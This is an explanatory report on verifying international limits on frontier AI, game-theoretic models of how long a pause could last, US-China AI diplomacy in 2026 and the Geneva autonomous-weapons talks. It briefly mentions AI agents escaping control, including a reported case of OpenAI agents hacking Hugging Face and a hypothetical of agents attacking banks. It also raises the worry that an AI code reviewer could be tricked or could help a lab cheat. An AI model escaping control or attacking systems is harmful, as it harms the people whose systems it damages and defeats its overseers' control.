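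| Power meters and reruns | Whether the declared work happened and accounts for all the computing | Needs development | Work small enough to fall within the margin of error |
| Satellite pictures | Large buildings, cooling and power lines | Ready | Small sites, and what the computers are doing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Ready | Small, loyal teams |
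| National intelligence | Secret projects and false declarations | Ready | Well-hidden projects, and anything a government can't reveal without exposing its sources |

The methods are more useful together. If three methods each missed a violation half the time, all three would miss it only one time in eight. This holds only if the methods fail independently. A government that frightened its engineers into silence, for example, would defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

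At present, verifying a treaty would have to rely mostly on people and spies. Baker and colleagues think those methods could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a state could probably evade technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress.

### Checking research

Supporters of a long halt also want to restrict research, because better algorithms would eventually let people build dangerous AI with fewer chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), who also worked on the draft treaty, lists 28 ways a government could check whether its rivals were obeying such restrictions. Some of these methods are not ready to use, and some may be undesirable.

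This research is hard to police mainly because much of it needs little equipment. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so such work could continue without breaking any rule about chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all groups of eight.

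Cheats would still need large experiments, which are easier to detect, because many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. Inspectors could examine the code for any training on monitored computers and look for unfamiliar algorithms. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but it couldn't use the algorithm in a large declared data centre without revealing it to inspectors. Inspecting code seems the most promising of the 28 methods, provided that no large data centre remains hidden.

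Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the best ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, with asylum for the whistleblower's family. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they may interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention also allows short-notice inspections anywhere in a member state, which the state cannot refuse, but no member has ever asked for one.

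For laboratories that operate openly, Scher suggests having AI read all their code and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Someone would have to check that each laboratory submitted all its code, and that the AI reviewer was competent, hard to trick and not helping anyone cheat.

A ban would also work partly by deterring research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut frontier AI research to 1 to 10 percent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, which is far from certain, improvements in algorithms that now take a year would take 10 to 100 years. A small state programme with talented staff might progress much faster.

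Verifying a limit gets harder as AI does more of the research. A secret project now needs skilled people, drawn from the thousands or tens of thousands who could do the work. They might report the project, or their colleagues and families might notice something. Once AI can do the work, a project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem for this reason. AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so governments may lose their best sources of information before they sign an agreement.

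A government with the power to read researchers' messages, monitor their computers and search their homes to check compliance with an AI limit could easily use the same power against dissidents. Whistleblower programmes carry much less of this risk, which is another reason to start with them.

### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

Verification has a political drawback that better instruments may not remove. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on weapons when both sides could save money by agreeing to stop. Fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could let its rival inspect everything. With perfect monitoring, the rival would notice any cheating immediately and be no worse off than without a deal.

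One explanation for why rival states fail to agree on arms limits is that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns where the guards stand and how the base could be attacked. A workable agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain by exploiting what it learned. Suppose an agreement needs a 60 percent chance of catching a cheat, but the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for a 40 percent chance. Then no agreement is possible, even if both states sincerely want one.

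Iraq is the most striking of their cases. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, yet he kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure that the programmes had ended, the inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons. The same office protected Saddam. The CIA was trying to have him overthrown and had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out. Many American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

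One way states have verified arms limits is to limit weapons that a rival can see without inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so governments could use spies and newspapers to check compliance with the naval treaties between the world wars. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and Britain didn't want inspectors to see how weak its defences were.

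The other solution is to use inspections that reveal very little. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded with narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory exit that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

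AI chips, like aircraft but unlike battleships, have civilian uses that make a limit harder to verify. Satellites can see a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a banned model or running a hospital's software. Data centres also hold unusually valuable secrets. An inspector who copied a trained model could use it the same day, whereas one who saw a missile factory would still need years to build a missile. A full list of data centres and their power supplies would help a state plan sabotage. Inspection may be easier in one respect, because private companies own most of the buildings and some of them contain no military secrets.

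Katzke and Futerman conclude from Coe and Vaynman's theory that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a limit on superintelligence, because governments that both feared it could accept less certain monitoring, provided each knew that the other was afraid.

### What START inspectors could see

START I and its successor, New START, are good examples of controlled openness. START I allowed 28 inspections a year at 70 sites in Russia and three other former Soviet states, while New START allowed 18 at 35 Russian sites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In ten of the 18, inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads first, so inspectors learned how many there were but not how they worked. Each missile also carried a unique identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours'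 notice before certain new missiles left the factory, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

An AI agreement could copy much of this. Chips could have unique identifiers, owners could report when they moved them, and a sealed device could report whether a data centre had broken a rule without revealing its models. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds other plausible similarities, including the need to protect sensitive information and keep count of technology that also has civilian uses. It also notes that states are probably less willing to accept expensive inspections for AI, because they treat AI security as a lower priority than nuclear weapons.

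START's inspections would be far too rare for AI, though. Eighteen inspections at 35 sites is about one visit per site every two years. That was tolerable because missile bases change slowly and satellites could watch them between visits. A data centre can switch from serving customers to training a model within minutes, so inspectors would need instruments permanently installed on site, or records that the owner can't alter.

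New START also allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads, so hiding ten more would have made little difference. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. A ban on superintelligence would set a limit of zero, and a single violation might be decisive.

### How long could a pause last?

Even with good monitoring, an agreement may not last long. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Some of the starting figures, such as the six-month lag, come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed most of the others. The figures describe a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates of real countries' abilities.

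If the leader stops and a follower six months behind secretly continues, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. It advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, so it slows down as the gap closes and there is less to learn. In the simplest version of the model, catching up takes ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month and u is the ratio of the follower's initial rate of progress from such learning to its rate from its own research. When u is about 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lag.

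During the pause, both countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so research could go twice as fast after a year. The longer a follower waits before cheating, the less time it needs to catch up once it starts. It would need 8.61 months if it started a year into the pause and 5.74 months if it started after two years, even though the gap between the two countries' AI hadn't changed.

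This matters because the leader has to discover a breakout before it becomes decisive. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. Gan calls the time available to the leader the response window and counts it from the start of the breakout, so it has to cover detection as well as response.

To find out how long a window the countries need, Gan scores each possible outcome. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks out secretly and succeeds gets 3.2, but if the other discovers the breakout in time and restarts its own programme, both get 1. If q is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. This equals the 2.5 from keeping the pause when q is about 0.32, so monitoring has to catch roughly one breakout in three.

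More monitoring catches breakouts sooner but costs more. A country gains 1.5 more from the agreement than from racing, so it won't pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, the most intensive monitoring that both countries would accept takes 18 months on average to discover a breakout, and has a 32 percent chance of discovering one within 6.89 months. The agreement can therefore last only until month 18.9, after which the response window is shorter than 6.89 months.

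| Change to the main example | Window needed (months) | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and check each other's | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
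| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer, and therefore more valuable to keep. Gan assumes it cuts the chance of a catastrophe during cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the countries buy more of it. By month 31.8, the pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs double, the countries would need a window of 13.79 months, but they never have more than 12.

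A trailing country with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, which is a problem if the two are to negotiate as equals. An agreement might be easier to keep while one country is clearly behind, but that country may not want to sign one then.

The exact dates are unreliable because the scores are invented and the results depend heavily on the assumed danger. If Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures, in which a race probably ends in catastrophe, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If a race is much less dangerous, the agreement hardly lasts at all at the original cost of monitoring. Being overtaken may also matter less than the model assumes. In Gan's example, a leader that waited out the whole pause while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

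A one-in-three chance of discovery is also a low standard. It deters a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but any breakout would still succeed about two times in three. To have a 90 percent chance of discovering one within 12 months, the countries would need more than three times as much monitoring as they are willing to buy. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the risk of exposing military secrets that worries Coe and Vaynman.

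The dates are less convincing than the general point that a growing stock of chips makes a pause less stable, even when everyone obeys it. Under most of Gan's assumptions, a five-year pause like Plan A's would be at risk unless something stopped the response window from shrinking. The most direct remedy is to limit the number of chips as well as their use. If computing power stopped growing, the window in this model would stay at 12 months.

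### What happens when a country leaves

A country can also leave openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit terms of earlier weapons and environmental treaties. None of them defines exactly when the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end for all members. Most of the arms control treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice if the member itself decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

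Good inspection procedures evidently don't save a treaty when its members no longer want it. The United States used a withdrawal clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still don't accept that it has left. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 without formally withdrawing. That treaty expired in February 2026, after the United States did not respond to a Russian proposal to observe its main limits for another year.

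Finke recommends a five-year AI agreement. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, and the members would need time to react if an outsider started building one.

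This might persuade cautious governments to join, since they could get out later. But a country that wanted the limits to end would only have to reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Companies could also spend the fifth year preparing to race as soon as the agreement expired. Limits that continued by default would be safer, though fewer governments might sign.

Leaving would do less harm if inspectors could stay until the notice period ended and the other members could restart on the same day as the departing country. That country would then gain no head start unless it had already been cheating. The draft treaty is stricter and requires a year's notice and the surrender of large groups of chips, but a country that has decided to leave may refuse to hand them over.

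Built-in controls would be harder to refuse. Finke mentions proposals for members to hold the keys to one another's AI computers, so that any member could stop the others' development by withholding its key. Plan A's switches would work similarly. But a government could withhold its key in an unrelated quarrel and shut down a rival's banks or hospitals. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. This would prevent some abuses but slow the response to a real breakout.

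Members could also encourage each other to stay by sharing safety research, chips or access to AI services that a country would lose if it left. A great power that can make its own chips may value these benefits much less than the chance of a decisive lead.

If one state breaks the limit, the others can threaten to resume racing, but that threat may not be credible. In Gan's model, a government resumes racing only if the power it would regain is worth more than the added cost and danger of a race. A government that thinks a race will probably end in catastrophe would do better to keep holding back, even after catching its rival cheating. The more danger governments see in AI, the more they need penalties that don't involve building it, such as sanctions, an end to chip sales or switching off computers.

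### Trials that would show whether verification is ready

Governments could learn a good deal about verification before signing an agreement. Chinese and Western researchers have already begun to study the problem together. Their paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for lessons in past cooperation. A practical trial could start with one data centre in each country.

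In the trial, engineers would run ordinary work in a data centre for several months and sometimes hide a forbidden training run in it, without telling the inspectors when. The trial should record how many hidden runs the inspectors found, how long it took to find them, and how often the inspectors accused an innocent operator. False alarms would be a serious problem in a real agreement. If inspectors checked 100 data centres every month with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, they would make about one false accusation a month.

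Each government should also let the other's best hackers attack the monitoring equipment. The hackers would try to steal a model through the equipment, feed it false readings and use it to learn about other work in the building. If they succeeded, Coe and Vaynman's problem would remain, even if the equipment detected cheating well.

A count of chips would be a simpler trial. Inspectors would compare factory records with the chips they could locate and work out how much computing power was missing. The count would have to include Chinese chips as well as Nvidia's. If hundreds of thousands of chips were unaccounted for, there could be a secret data centre large enough to make the other checks pointless.

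To test whether limits on AI research can be verified, a government could pay a small team to work secretly on a harmless problem with eight chips, and see whether investigators found the team. They probably wouldn't. If they didn't, an agreement should not depend on catching every small team, and inspectors should concentrate on stopping such teams from using their discoveries in large data centres.

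Finally, officials should rehearse the whole response, from the first suspicious reading to the decision to act. They would have to agree on what the evidence meant, share it without exposing their spies, and get approval from leaders who might prefer not to believe it. In Gan's example, each month the leading state takes to restart shortens the agreement's life by about four months. If a rehearsal took half a year, better sensors alone would not make the agreement work.

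## What US-China talks and the autonomous weapons negotiations have produced

No government has yet signed an AI agreement that would need inspectors. The United States and China have made a few short statements of principle and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In Geneva, a much larger group of states has spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons without opening negotiations on a treaty.

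Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military action. Early on 21 November, a conference of 128 states in Geneva gave up on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, largely because Russia and the United States opposed it.

### The first attempts, in 2024

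American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, led the American team with a colleague from the State Department. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese team. The Americans raised the dangers of advanced AI and complained that China was misusing it, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their companies. The two governments issued separate statements and had not held a second round when President Biden left office eight months later.

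The meeting probably failed because neither government intended to change the policy the other objected to most. The United States regarded its chip controls as a matter of national security, and China regarded its domestic use of AI as its own business.

Biden and Xi made more progress on a narrower subject. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting. Neither side had to give up much, since the United States had made human control of nuclear launches its official policy in 2022 and no Chinese leader is known to have wanted a machine to decide. The statement also doesn't cover AI that might advise the person deciding. A president with six minutes to act on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles, and no time to check it, would still be in control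 as the statement defines it.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president in nine years. Fudan University credits it with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published at Stanford University, is more guarded about the new consultation channels the leaders announced.

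By July, officials were planning to discuss AI around Xi's return visit in September. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. The American lead makes that doubtful, but the reaction shows how easily a rival can mistake an offer to talk for weakness.

US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes. Xi visited Washington a few days later, and each government then published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists, which match almost sentence for sentence. In them, the two governments promise a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents.

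The two governments' accounts differ in two small ways. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while China promised it "in" November. The White House also called AI "super intelligence" and said the two sides had agreed on the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese version uses "AI" throughout.

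Because the two texts use different names and define neither, a government could use the wording as an excuse to keep quiet about an embarrassing accident. No superintelligence, in the usual sense of the word, exists yet, so a channel for superintelligence incidents would have no use yet. "AI incidents", on the other hand, could include a self-driving car hitting a lamp post. Presumably neither government intends a reading that narrow or that broad.

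China's list, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), came with a separate promise that the two militaries would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told its reporter that the contacts between officials could make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy alone would.

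The negotiators left the details for November because they were short of time, a person involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What will the US-China AI dialogue in November discuss?") lists the questions they still had to settle:

- what counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control;
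- which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and with what information;
- what happens to a country that fails to report one;
- how to bring more countries into the discussion.

These are the right questions, but nobody has published any answers. It isn't even clear whether the dialogue met in November. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the summit, mentions no session. Five days later the Chinese magazine Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (roughly, "What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss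 next?") with a caption that still described the meeting as due that month. The caption is only weak evidence that the meeting hadn't happened, since an editor may have reused an old one. If officials did meet, they seem not to have published the results.

Bessent described the summit's main result on AI in a television interview on 20 November, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Only the first promise would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit. Bessent used "major" again when he repeated the point.

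The Chinese account doesn't confirm either version. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions. This is weaker than the Lima outcome, where both governments published the same commitment. China may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but so far the public has only an American minister's word for it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI.

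| Meeting | What the leaders agreed | Who announced it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | A definition of control, and any way to check |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Both governments, in slightly different words | Which incidents to report, who answers, and what follows |
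| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military action | The US treasury secretary | A published text, Chinese confirmation, the meaning of "major", and any way to check |

The US and Chinese governments can apparently now talk about AI safety while arguing about chips, a clear improvement since 2024. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The leaders still met and discussed AI.

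### What the incident channel still lacks

A warning channel could be the most useful of these results, because it doesn't require either country to give anything up. If an American company's AI agents escaped and began attacking Chinese banks, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. An early call from Washington could prevent retaliation and help Chinese engineers stop the agents.

But the governments have not said which incidents would warrant a call. When agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, apparently none of the damage was in China, so the United States might reasonably have kept silent, but China could reasonably have wanted to know that a leading American laboratory had lost control of its agents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out just before Shenzhen that the public statements also leave out who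 would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

Staffing matters because the two countries' record with hotlines is poor. Their defence ministries have had one since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. Chinese officials tend to see a crisis call as something to grant when relations are good, while Americans tend to see it as most necessary when relations are bad. An AI channel would have to reach technical staff who could answer within minutes, without first asking their leaders whether the political climate allowed it.

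Governments also have reasons not to report, because an honest warning shows a rival what their AI can do and how its safeguards failed. This is a version of the problem that Coe and Vaynman found with weapons inspections. The two governments could reduce it by agreeing to report only what the other needs to defend itself, such as the addresses the agents are operating from and how to recognise them.

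The Cold War offers some encouragement, because the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline before they agreed which events called for a warning. They agreed on the hotline in 1963, in a published memorandum with an annex that specified the equipment and the cable route. They agreed on a list of events only in 1971, and it included any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. But the 1963 hotline at least had a text that both sides had signed and a machine at each end.

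Verification is a much bigger problem for the Shenzhen principle than for the channel. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could switch it from one mode to the other with a software update. Satellites can't detect the difference. Inspectors might examine training manuals and command procedures, but an army is unlikely to show those to its main rival.

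### Thirteen years in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Members of this 1980 treaty add separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it. One of the five protocols so far bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays can't detect, and the others cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and unexploded munitions. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers was the most recent to ban a weapon.

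The CCW decides by consensus, which in practice means that any of its 128 parties can block a decision by objecting. Under this rule, the large military powers take part because they know they can't lose a vote, but one determined state can hold up all the others.

In 2013 the members agreed to start talking about autonomous weapons. A formal group of government experts followed in 2017. By 2019 the group had agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. A review conference in 2021 failed to open treaty negotiations. In 2023 the members gave the experts until 2026 to formulate "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

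Outside the CCW, support for rules was growing. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. But the CCW's experts met for the last time in September 2026, and *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the United States as well as Russia stood in the way. The group ended with a much weakened report.

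### The last night of the 2026 conference

Russia delayed the Seventh Review Conference as soon as it opened on 16 November by disputing the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A clear majority still supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, says that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to finish within a year.

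The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who favours binding rules. The table follows the wording through the last two days as Løvold describes it.

| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with every key part in square brackets, meaning still in dispute, and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
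| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that would presumably be a protocol, then the same without that presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions are gone |
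| Just before 5:00 | The conference ends with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Each of these changes made the wording weaker. A protocol is a treaty, but an instrument could be a non-binding declaration. States that negotiate a text mean to adopt it, whereas experts can elaborate one for years without any such intention. An instrument without prohibitions or restrictions might only restate existing law. The phrase Russia refused comes almost word for word from the convention's title, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons".

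The majority made most of the concessions. By two in the morning it had given up the promise of a treaty, and Russia still objected. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. That may have been true, but it was also convenient, because the meeting ran on consensus and the other delegations could only persuade the person in the room. American objections had also done much to weaken the text by then, so nobody knows whether the United States would have allowed a stronger mandate if Russia had given way.

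### What each side wanted

The laws of war already require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Russia argues that these rules cover autonomous weapons like any others. It also wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

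Most of the other governments reply that these rules were not written for machines that choose targets. The rules assume that a commander with some knowledge of the situation judges whether harm to civilians would be excessive. If a commander sends out a weapon that picks its own target six hours later, after a school bus has arrived, it is hard to say who made that judgement or whom a court should hold responsible. For this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

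The United States prefers voluntary norms. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed, though not China or Russia. At the Geneva talks in 2018, it argued that more automation could spare civilians by making weapons more accurate. This may be true of some weapons, and a careless ban could rule them out, but a protocol could allow accurate weapons while banning those that nobody can predict or stop.

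Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is a large majority for starting negotiations, but it probably overstates how close the conference was to a treaty, because some of the states open to negotiating might have objected to the details later.

The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. It is a step forward, but a small one. The experts were previously asked to formulate elements of an instrument, and they now have a mandate to write the instrument itself. The Swiss government says the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Red Cross regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots criticised it as a diluted mandate.

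### The next two years, and treaties made elsewhere

The experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States and Russia can object to the wording, the recommendation and the adoption. If a protocol were adopted, they could still decline to join it. But they have good reason to block one, because it would set a standard for judging their conduct and might put pressure on their allies and on companies that make parts for the weapons.

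Løvold concludes that states wanting rules must now look outside the CCW. States have done this before, with landmines. In May 1996 the CCW's members agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any government that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign one. States drew up the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block it. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. The treaty opened for signature on schedule, and 122 states signed it. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions after the CCW refused in 2006 to negotiate a ban.

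States can also use the General Assembly to get around a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. If the experts working under the new Geneva mandate produce a good draft by 2028, its supporters could also take it to a forum that decides by vote, so the mandate has some value even if the United States and Russia never accept the result.

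The landmine treaty also shows how much such a route can achieve. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the open trade in mines has nearly stopped. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Members that felt safe have kept to the treaty, while Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left it because they fear a Russian attack.

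A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face this problem sooner. Mines were easier to give up because they were cheap and of limited use to a modern army, and inspectors could count the stockpiles. Autonomy is software, and many armies expect to depend on it. A treaty without the great powers could still keep such weapons out of most countries' arsenals and police forces, and make selling them embarrassing. But it would do little to slow an arms race between the United States, China and Russia.

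### Why two rivals agreed faster than 128 states

Part of the explanation is the number of states that must agree. If each state independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a text, two states will agree 98 percent of the time, but 128 states will agree only about 28 percent of the time. A large meeting under a consensus rule can therefore fail even if almost everybody is reasonable.

In Geneva, though, the main objectors were two great powers, and they would probably have objected even if only three states had been negotiating. The more important difference between the two sets of talks is how much states had to accept. Bessent described a principle with no published text and no means of enforcement, while the majority in Geneva wanted to start work on rules that would bind armies and that courts and critics could quote.

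The two subjects also differ in what a state gains by cheating. A country that let a machine decide on a nuclear launch would gain very little and might start a war by accident. It therefore has good reason to keep its promise whatever its rival does, and a promise alone is nearly enough. Battlefield drones are much closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's radio signals, so a drone that can finish its attack after losing contact with its operator has an advantage whether or not the enemy has such drones too. A promise alone would do little to keep states from using them.

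The Shenzhen principle avoids this difficulty by not restricting those drones. If a general ordered an offensive by 10,000 drones that chose their own targets, a human would have launched the operation, and both governments could say they had kept their word. The United States could therefore support the principle in Shenzhen and oppose negotiations in Geneva without contradicting itself. China drew a similar line in 2018, when it backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly, as weapons that nobody can stop once started, that few armies would want one.

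The Shenzhen understanding therefore does very little at present to restrain military AI. It could do more if both militaries wrote it into their orders and defined "major". In a crisis, when the temptation would be greatest, commanders would then at least find it harder to propose letting a machine decide whether to attack. The Geneva mandate does not yet restrain anyone, but it should at least produce a text that other governments can use.

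None of these results limits the training or development of advanced AI, which is what supporters of a binding limit want most. The incident channel comes closest to addressing the danger they describe, since it is meant for use when a company loses control of its AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Even if they settle nothing else there, they could improve the channel considerably by publishing one text in both languages, naming the office in each capital that will answer, and arranging a test call.
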